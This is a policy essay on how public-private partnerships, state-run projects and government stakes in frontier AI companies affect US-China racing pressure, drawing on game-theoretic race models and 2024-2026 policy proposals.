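# Public-Private Partnerships for Frontier AI and Their Effect on Geopolitical Racing

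## Partnerships, state-run projects and racing pressure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build these models at very high cost. Governments expect military and economic advantage from them. Governments also fear what criminals or hostile states could do with them, and some officials and researchers fear that future models could escape human control. So governments increasingly want a say in how companies develop them.

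A state-run project is a single programme that a government owns or directs, like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An alternative is a public-private partnership, in which a government and companies share costs, decisions, risks or benefits while the companies stay in private hands. Supporters of partnerships claim that they would make AI development safer without provoking rival states, above all China, into a race. The goal of that race would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability.

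### What counts as a partnership

The term "public-private partnership" comes from infrastructure. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* (2021) defines it as a long-term contract under which a private party provides a public asset or service, takes on much of the risk and management responsibility, and is paid according to its performance. A typical example is a toll road that a company finances, builds and runs for decades in return for the tolls. The definition excludes ordinary service contracts and construction contracts that end when the builder hands over the finished asset. The World Bank acknowledges that no single definition is accepted internationally. A 2008 OECD study, quoted in the training guide *PPP Certification*, counted everything from loose, informal cooperation to formal joint venture companies as partnerships.

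Writers on AI use "public-private partnership" in the loose sense, and they have little choice. A road contract works because both sides can describe the road in advance and assign each risk to whoever handles it best. Nobody can specify in advance everything a frontier model will be able to do. No company could pay for the worst accidents that people fear from one either, so the public bears that part of the risk regardless of the contract's terms.

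Government involvement in a private industry can run from almost nothing to outright ownership:

| Form | What the government does | Example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Advises and asks; the company may refuse | A food company recalls a product at a health agency's request |
| Contract | Pays for a product or service | A city pays a firm to collect its rubbish |
| Mandatory testing | Forbids sale until the product passes | A drug company must show that a medicine works and is safe before selling it |
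| Joint venture | Sets up and owns a business together with a company | A city and a private operator jointly own the local waterworks |
| Public shareholding | Buys part of an existing company | The US government took a majority stake in the carmaker General Motors in 2009 and later sold it |
| Full ownership | Owns and runs the whole enterprise | The US Postal Service |

Full ownership is not a partnership under any definition, and mandatory testing on its own is closer to regulation. Governments mix these forms. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, examined the AI programmes of nine governments and found that a single country often uses one approach for chips or data centres and another for models. They describe contracting as quick, because the firms already have what the government needs, but warn that it can entrench the few firms that dominate the market and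 that officials who buy everything in may lose the ability to judge what they are buying.

### Control without ownership

The rows of the table do not form a scale of increasing government control. In August 2025 the US government bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, 9.9 percent of the company, and became its largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants Intel was already due to receive. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts government stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and calls them bids for control, but owning a tenth of the shares does not by itself let a shareholder dictate what a company makes.

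The government does not own Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but in February 2026 Pentagon officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use the company's software with or without its agreement, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) presents the Pentagon's later blacklisting of Anthropic and the share purchases as parts of the same turn towards intervention.

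In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used the term "soft nationalization" for a gradual rise in government control over AI companies that stops short of full ownership. It works mainly through contracts, rules and security powers, though the government may also buy shares. They expected the US government to use more and more policy levers as its national security concerns grew, and they listed thirteen sets of levers, each ranging from mild to severe. To limit development, for example, the government might first ask companies to report their largest training runs, then require approval before a run starts, then license developers, and in an extreme case ban some work. Cheng and Katzke meant this as a forecast and did not recommend any of these measures.

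They thought a full takeover unlikely for practical reasons. Private investors had put more than a trillion dollars into the industry. Several of the leading AI laboratories belonged to giant companies whose whole strategy depended on them, and a forced purchase would bring years of litigation and might make the United States lose its lead. They also pointed out that a government can control AI without owning it. A government mostly wants control over AI in cyber operations and weapons, and over what reaches China. It can get that while owning little or nothing and leaving commercial uses mostly alone, so ownership would add a great deal of trouble for little benefit.

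A good objection is that these obstacles may hold only while officials see AI as one more industry. A government convinced that superintelligence would decide the fate of nations would find the money and change the law. Cheng and Katzke accepted that this could happen, but they expected officials to take some years to become that alarmed and to use softer measures in the meantime. The boundaries of "nationalization" are also unclear. Most industries have government contracts, inspections and reporting duties, and nobody would call American aviation nationalized. At the other extreme, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single AGI project under direct government control and notes that it would not require literal nationalization, though the practical result could be similar.

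The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the United States as "already moving along the soft-nationalization path". It begins its account with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act to impose reporting duties on developers of powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so policy has not moved only in one direction. Still, a threat to commandeer a company's software goes much further than the reporting duties in Biden's order.

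### Two races

Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety work or release AI systems early for fear that a rival will be first. Companies and states both face it, for different reasons.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), Belfield (2025) attributes AI companies' hurry to competitors, shareholders and limited cash. The companies also don't pay for most of the harm that a bad release does to outsiders. States worry that a rival with better AI would use it against their security, sovereignty or international standing.

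Either kind of race reduces investment in safety and the freedom to slow down or pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper suggests that safety work would be most valuable during that period. It adds that competition among companies can also encourage safety. A company may scrutinise a competitor's model for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, or sell a safer product if customers can tell the difference. The paper does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

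The case for states racing to build AGI is more fragile than it looks because it depends on what rival states are doing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize this case and identify four assumptions behind it, one of which is that another state is already racing or soon will be. If China is not planning to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to do so.

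*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Matthew Rendall and the same two scholars, returns to the question of whether China is racing and answers that it does not obviously seem to be. China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Washington's conduct is inconsistent too, since it has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and Rendall and colleagues qualify their answer with "yet". Their main worry is that China will start racing because Americans keep saying that a race is under way.

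Companies have helped to spread that announcement. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a cluster of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China and AGI. Companies that want lighter rules have a clear motive, since they do better when officials believe a foreign rival is close behind. Commercial competition can thus worsen the contest between states.

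### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in conflict even if neither wants it. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. The others respond, the first state takes their response as proof of hostility, and the cycle escalates. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls the dilemma the key to how states with compatible goals end up in competition and even at war.

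In a 1903 memorandum quoted by Jervis, the British army considered building a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a "defensive advantage". If only Russia built one, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, each would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The army recommended building, without mentioning the option that neither side build. It also described the advantage from the same railway as defensive or offensive depending on who built it.

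Jervis found that the dilemma eases under two conditions: when defenders have the advantage over attackers, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI meets both conditions poorly. Some analysts fear that it will favour attackers, for instance by helping them to design biological weapons, though others disagree. Offensive and defensive preparations are also hard to tell apart, because the same data centre can train a medical assistant or a tool for breaking into power stations. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they would count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are often wrong. A foreign government has to guess at intentions from whatever else it can observe, such as who is in charge and whether soldiers are present.

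### How easing one race can worsen the other

Merging the leading American companies into one project shows the problem well. With no domestic competitors left there would be less reason to rush a release, although teams inside the project might still compete, and ordinary regulation might have achieved much of the same. The effect on China is harder to call. Pooling all the chips would speed the project up, and Forethought notes the odd consequence that a faster American programme could mean less racing, since a country with a long lead can afford to spend some of it on caution. (Formal models of technology races try to work out when a lead has this effect.)

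China could respond, however, by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the American models, or blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. And if politicians had presented the project to voters as the way to beat China, it would be awkward to pause it when a pause mattered most. Forethought's best guess, in what it calls a rough research note, is that racing between the two countries would probably intensify. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Gideon Futerman raise a similar objection to state superintelligence projects in general.

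A government that kept its distance from its AI companies would give foreign rivals little cause for alarm, but it would leave those companies free to race each other as hard as they liked. That distance may not last. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), rivalry between states pushes governments towards centralization and closer involvement in frontier AI in the name of security, while the accompanying mistrust blocks the verification that any joint safeguards would depend on.

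### The case for partnership

Belfield argues for partnership over nationalization because a few large companies hold nearly all the chips, skilled people and data that frontier AI needs. Their investors already spend tens of billions of dollars expecting a return. To nationalize these companies, the government would have to pay their market price, which runs into trillions of dollars, or seize them and face fierce legal and political opposition. Under a partnership, the companies would help willingly because they could profit.

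Governments bring security and legitimacy, which companies can't easily buy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses a five-level scale to grade the protection of model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy and run them. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs. Keeping out a hostile intelligence service requires the top two levels, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites RAND's finding that this may be impossible without government help. Legitimacy matters because, if advanced AI changes society as deeply as its developers expect, citizens have a claim to be consulted, and a company's board of directors cannot substitute for that consultation.

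Partnerships also affect how rival countries see a project. According to Belfield, a rival may fear, among other things, a surprise attack in which a single leader secretly decides to use advanced AI against it. Such a plan is hard to keep secret if companies and allied governments must first agree to it. Partners also have to tell one another when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much computing power it will use, and the government could pass an edited version of that information to the rival. The managers of the Manhattan Project, by contrast, hid its funding from Congress and even from the vice president.

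Parts of this argument conflict. Much of the reassurance comes from allied governments' involvement, so a partnership between Washington and American companies alone would reassure less. Strict security protects the weights, but it also hides the work from the foreign observers the partnership is supposed to reassure, and Belfield notes that secrecy fed the Cold War panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap". Belfield also counts a clear lead over China as an advantage because a leader has time to be careful, but that lead is what Beijing has reason to fear.

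Whether a partnership lowers racing pressure therefore depends on its terms, and four questions about those terms matter most.

- Who decides? A company may or may not be able to refuse a government demand, and a government may or may not be able to stop a release. Only someone with the power to halt the work can slow it down.
- Who profits? If a company earns more by releasing sooner, and the government holds shares in it, both have a financial reason not to wait.
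- What can rivals see? A foreign government that knows when training runs take place, and what the safety tests found, has less to guess at than one that sees only a fence.
- How close is the arrangement to the military? A rival that watches a defence ministry set the terms for a company's models has reason to treat all of them as potential weapons, including the ones that help people with their taxes.

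## What models of a technology race imply for partnerships

Economists and political scientists use game theory to work out how terms like these affect a race. They give each developer a goal and a set of choices, then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the results shouldn't be read as forecasts. The models are useful for working out whether a change in terms raises or lowers the danger, and why.

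### Two developers and a shared prize

Suppose two companies are trying to build the same powerful AI system, and each works either safely or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If they choose differently, the fast company wins 90 percent of the time. A fast winner causes a disaster 40 percent of the time, and a safe winner never does. Winning without a disaster is worth 100 to a company, and any other outcome is worth 0.

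If both companies work safely, each can expect 50. If one switches to fast while the other stays safe, it can expect 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54, so it gains by switching. The other company can then expect only 10, and does better by speeding up too. Each can then expect 30, and the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 40 percent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by going fast whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they both stayed safe.

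Now suppose the companies form a partnership in which the loser receives 50 from shared profits, provided there is no disaster.

| One company's expected payoff | No sharing | Loser receives 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 75 |
| Fast against a safe rival | 54 | 59 |
| Safe against a fast rival | 10 | 37 |
| Both fast | 30 | 45 |

A company now loses 16 points by switching to racing when its rival is working safely, so both will keep working safely if each trusts the other to do so. But a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, scoring 45 instead of 37, so a race that has already started will not stop by itself. With these payoffs, a company should work safely if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival is doing the same.

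The table assumes that the loser's 50 comes on top of the winner's 100, perhaps because safe AI creates more wealth than one company can capture. If the 50 came out of the winner's 100 instead, both companies would earn the same whoever won, so neither would have any reason to race, and they might also have little reason to invest. A much smaller share would solve part of the problem, because anything above 10 is enough to stop a company from breaking away when its rival is safe.

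Fear of disaster restrains companies less than it seems to. If companies don't share profits and each loses 100 in a disaster instead of nothing, a company does better to stay safe when its rival stays safe. But when its rival races, the company gets −10 by racing and −26 by staying safe, because holding back only lowers the chance of disaster from 40 to 36 percent. In the model of the race to AGI in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a more damaging catastrophe even widens the range of conditions under which developers deploy AI too early, though sharing the prize, or making developers pay for the harm they cause, can restore restraint.

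Researchers disagree about whether states face the dilemma in the left-hand column or the problem of trust in the right-hand column. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, supports the second view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### A developer outside the partnership

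A third developer, based in a rival state, now enters the model. It shares no profits with the two partners and gets none from them. With the same odds as before, any fast developer is nine times as likely to win as any safe one. If both partners work safely, the outsider can expect 49 by racing and 33 by working safely, so it races.

If the partners stay safe, the outsider wins nine times out of eleven and each partner can expect less than 14. If one partner switches to fast, it can expect 31, and if both switch, each can expect 30. Even partners who trusted each other completely would agree to race. All three developers therefore go fast, and the risk of disaster is again 40 percent.

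This result depends on the outsider being as strong as the partners. If the outsider, racing at full speed, would beat two careful partners only a quarter of the time, each partner's expected payoff is 56 if it stays safe and 55 if it switches, so staying safe is still slightly better. A profit-sharing partnership among American companies might therefore discourage them from racing while China is well behind, but stop working as China catches up, when it would matter most.

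The partners could offer the outsider an incentive to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small.

### More rivals and more enmity

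Much of the research on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise succeeds.

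A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling, μ. When μ is high, capability decides the race and cutting corners on safety gains little.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*. More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

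| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Paying the loser 50, as in the example above, amounts to cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to the model and finds that the pledge makes competition safer, but leaves the case of rivals in different countries to future research.

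Adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In most cases, though, Armstrong and colleagues favour fewer teams and suggest encouraging groups to merge. A merger of American companies would reduce the number of teams but might increase enmity with China. The model excludes enmity above 1, so it does not cover a government that would rather risk disaster than see its rival win.

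### What rivals know about each other

The table also shows that a race is safest when teams do not know whether they are ahead or behind, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Once teams can see each other's positions, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and two evenly matched teams take hardly any. This is a problem for any plan to reassure China through openness.

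*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that the danger of a race depends on how much luck it involves. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, whereas this paper models two states in a race where luck also affects who wins. It defines "decisiveness" as how reliably a small advantage brings victory. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting on safety then greatly raises a state's chance of winning.

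Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes the race safer. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drop their precautions if they learn that they are close. Openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability when luck plays a large part in who wins, and more dangerous when small advantages are decisive. In the main simulation, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous once a net lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

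They illustrate this with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check, thought they were behind and built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviets were ahead, though not by much. It also sped up the American programme, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

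The cases are hand-picked, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. They suggest judging it by how confident the participants are. Early estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it invested heavily. If AI developers become equally sure of the remaining steps to superintelligence, publishing exact capabilities could become riskier just as governments become more eager to know them.

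In both models, information means knowing who is ahead, and the players choose only once. Real developers can watch their rivals and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. Pacing means slowing down to stay level with safety research.

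Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. If the risk of disaster from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. Between these two values, either pacing or unconditional racing can last, much as in the example with shared profits. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this range is from 0.5 to 1.

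In that middle range, the threat of a renewed race can deter both companies from speeding up, but only if each quickly notices when the other does. A company that can hide its best models until release may build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay in detection by having outside evaluators, such as staff from the nonprofit METR, work inside companies. A government partner could also monitor domestic companies this way, but that would reassure China only if China received the findings and believed them.

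*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that faster detection can also backfire for companies deciding when to stop racing for good. Each suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If each would quickly learn that its rival had stopped, it loses little by racing until then, so both may wait for the other to go first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can break an agreement to stop together, while a large one makes it safe for a company to stop first.

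### Subsidies and the size of a lead

A government can also make computing power cheaper for a chosen company, for instance by building its data centres. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) asked when this makes a disaster less likely. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety.

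Three parameters matter most. The first, α, measures how fast safety improves with computing power, β measures how fast performance improves with it, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more capable. (The pacing model uses α and β for different quantities.) When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power for all of them lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, quadrupling the computing power spent on safety and on performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster.

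A subsidy to one developer has a less predictable effect. A small subsidy can lower safety by intensifying competition. A large enough one makes the risk arbitrarily small, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. Jensen and colleagues add that a large subsidy has this effect only if the prize is fixed. A developer that profits from more powerful AI even without a competitor will still hurry to some extent.

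In the model, subsidizing the company that cares most about safety reliably improves safety only if that company thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference is modest, the subsidy often reduces safety. Subsidizing the company that fears disaster more can also reduce safety, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. In many cases, a subsidy to the more reckless company does more good.

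Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. The results still suggest that moderate support for a national champion, the kind governments usually give, can be worse than none. Support large enough to end the contest might work between companies, but a foreign state that believes its survival is at stake will not drop out because chips have become expensive, and it may treat such a subsidy as the threat it feared.

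Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. In their model, consolidation can sometimes help, and so can the entry of a cautious public developer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on the size of the market.

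A larger lead can also either reduce or increase the danger. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, when the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Up to that maximum, a leader twice as far ahead can be twice as careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile country that is behind does not use the risky technology until it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that research found that a wider gap lowers the danger when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The case for letting a careful democracy get far ahead therefore depends on China not seeing the lead itself as a disaster.

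Experiments with people give similar results. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and they took their opponent's earlier choices into account. In a game of this type described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move takes a company forward by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves add to the chance that the company loses all its earnings. Only the company that made the unsafe moves bears that loss, whereas an AI disaster would harm everybody, so the game leaves out one of the main reasons to race.

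### Slowing down alone or together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares companies that set their own pace with companies bound by a common rule. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that beats top human experts in every field. Under a common limit on research, chosen to suit the companies jointly, the same transition takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

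Gan's 75 percent and 18 months are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way and most of the benefit is lost. If every company must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, but may still race, the risk falls only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies may go.

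Gan also estimates how much of the hurry comes from the prize for winning and how much from each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, removing the prize closes 65 percent. Gan set the strength of the prize so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so the result partly reflects that choice. Still, it suggests that a partnership that changes only who pays for accidents leaves a large part of the problem in place.

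### What the models leave out

These models mostly leave out domestic politics. They treat each state as a single player with a fixed goal, although a real partnership brings together officials, executives and investors who want different things. A president who has promised voters victory over China may refuse a pause that would benefit the country, and the next president may end a pause that is working. Emery-Xu and colleagues do let governments differ in how much they want to avoid a disaster. In their model, a cautious state takes fewer precautions when it faces a careless rival than when it faces another cautious state.

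None of the three main models includes spying, and in all of them a developer's progress helps only that developer. Emery-Xu and colleagues name spying as a subject for future work and cite an estimate that it brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. If China can steal American AI models, a subsidy to an American company is partly a subsidy to its Chinese rivals, and the lead that was meant to allow for caution shrinks.

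Finally, the models mostly assume that developers know what safety work will achieve. Jensen and colleagues let developers be wrong about how difficult that work is, but those developers still know what their rivals believe. In the worked example, profit-sharing keeps two companies working safely because both know that a fast winner causes disaster 40 percent of the time. A company that puts the risk at 10 percent expects a payoff of 86 from racing against a safe partner and only 75 from staying safe. It will break the partnership in good faith, as will any company that puts the risk below about 22 percent. Careful work may also fail, and if a safe winner causes a disaster more than about 23 percent of the time, racing becomes the better choice even for companies that agree on every number.

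## Proposals for a state-run or state-owned AI project

Supporters of partnerships have to argue against two alternatives: a state-run crash programme to reach AGI or superintelligence before China does, and public ownership of part or all of the AI companies. Public ownership appeals mostly to people who want citizens to share the profits or elected officials to control the technology.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

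The best-known call for a crash programme is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the bipartisan commission's 32 recommendations is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The commission wanted Congress to offer companies multiyear contracts, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and the Pentagon to give the work national priority, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Despite the name, this plan is closer to a large defence contract, and the commission did not ask for a government laboratory. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but the government paid for the plants and owned them.

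A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Rendall and colleagues later found little public evidence of a Chinese effort that would justify such a race.

In 2025, the commission's top recommendation was instead a single federal body for economic statecraft, meaning tools such as sanctions and export controls, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The comparison with the atomic bomb project persisted, though. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

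### The security case

The commission left the details open. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) tried to supply them after a year of research and more than 100 interviews with special forces veterans, intelligence officers, AI researchers and others. They first argue that an American breakthrough could reach China's military before it reaches the Pentagon, because Chinese spies are free to break into American AI companies while American agencies may not spy on those companies. They conclude that the United States has no lead until the companies are secure.

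They also toured a large data centre with former special forces soldiers. One of the visitors described how equipment costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, and the head of security there guessed that repairs would take at least six months. Sabotage could also start in the factory. A server contains a small controller chip that monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of these chips, so an attacker who tampered with them could get into many data centres at once.

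Outsiders can't check much of this because Harris and Harris blacked out long passages and relied largely on anonymous sources for their claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer. The physical weaknesses are easier to believe, partly because companies have had little reason to prepare for attacks by a foreign army.

Harris and Harris propose that the United States slow China's progress and secure its own research before pushing on towards superintelligence. A long lead and better intelligence on China would also give Washington the option of not building superintelligence at all if nobody could control it. They report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, but they still propose that the project develop ways to verify a treaty without relying on trust.

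Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted doubted that the government could manage the project day to day. Harris and Harris would probably give oversight to the Department of Energy and leave the companies to build the AI. Cost is another reason to involve the private sector. The largest data-centre companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Under the plan, investors would keep paying for more capable AI and would earn returns on any models the project could safely sell, while taxpayers would pay for security, control research and oversight. The most detailed plan for a national superintelligence project is therefore a public-private partnership designed to work alongside intelligence agencies and the military.

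### Shares in the AI companies

Debate over government ownership grew quickly in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported that American officials were considering such stakes and that President Trump had confirmed it. The government already held shares in Intel and other chipmakers, as well as in mining and quantum computing companies. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), it often obtained its stakes in return for federal money that was supposed to come without such conditions. Fortune (2026) cited a Cato Institute count of roughly 20 companies in which the government held stakes. An AI developer that isn't waiting for a federal grant has less reason than Intel to agree to give the government a stake.

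Senator Bernie Sanders wanted far more than the administration was discussing. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that he proposed a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock. His bill would put half of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promoting a smaller public stake for months, and by July the proposed figure was 5 percent. Tom's Hardware noted that the plan would also include Google, Meta and Anthropic, none of which had said it would take part. The news came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government with such a stake would have a financial interest in its decisions about whether to hold back a model.

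That interest might be weak. Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, less than 1 percent of annual federal spending. Voters could care more about the value of the shares than the Treasury does. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured using the shares to seed Trump Accounts, a type of investment account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. A safety pause that reduced the balance of a child's account by a tenth would be hard to defend at an election. The problem would be greater with the Sanders fund, because its promised dividend would come to about 5 percent of the fund's value every year. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so for now the money would have to come from rising share prices. However, the fund would hold half the votes and could use them to slow the companies down.

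CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* reports that the US government owns no part of the chip designers Nvidia and AMD but takes a share of their revenue from China in exchange for letting them sell certain chips there. The government used to restrict these sales on security grounds, so taking a share of the revenue creates a much more direct conflict of interest than a 5 percent shareholding would. Quartz suggested that a government stake could lead allies to distrust American AI companies much as the United States distrusted the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

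In late August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) still described government stakes in AI firms as potential, and no agreement with a leading AI developer appears to have been reached by early December.

### Calls for full nationalization

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over both companies entirely if investors give up on them. They doubt that either company can make a lasting profit, because a new model loses its value within months and competitors give away models nearly as good. Under their proposal, the government would turn the research teams into national laboratories and run the data centres like public utilities.

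A state-owned developer of this kind need not race. Schneier and Sanders want it to focus on making AI useful, abandon the pursuit of AGI and stop competing through ever larger training runs. But their plan would leave Google, Meta and other private developers in business, so it would remove two companies from the domestic race without ending it. It also takes effect only if the market collapses, when the pressure to race might be falling anyway.

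Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies immediately and without compensation, because their owners control what Ackerman calls a weapon of mass destruction. The Fifth Amendment would be an obstacle, since it requires just compensation for private property that the government takes. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but seizing them under a defence law would give that state direct control of their models.

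Adam Thierer had already argued against public ownership in June, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He was responding to Senator Sanders and the Trump administration. Thierer argues that officials would pick winners, that new firms would struggle to enter the market, and that politicians would use their influence over AI models to control what people can say and read. He cites U.S. Steel as a warning, because the government used a special share to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. He would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulation.

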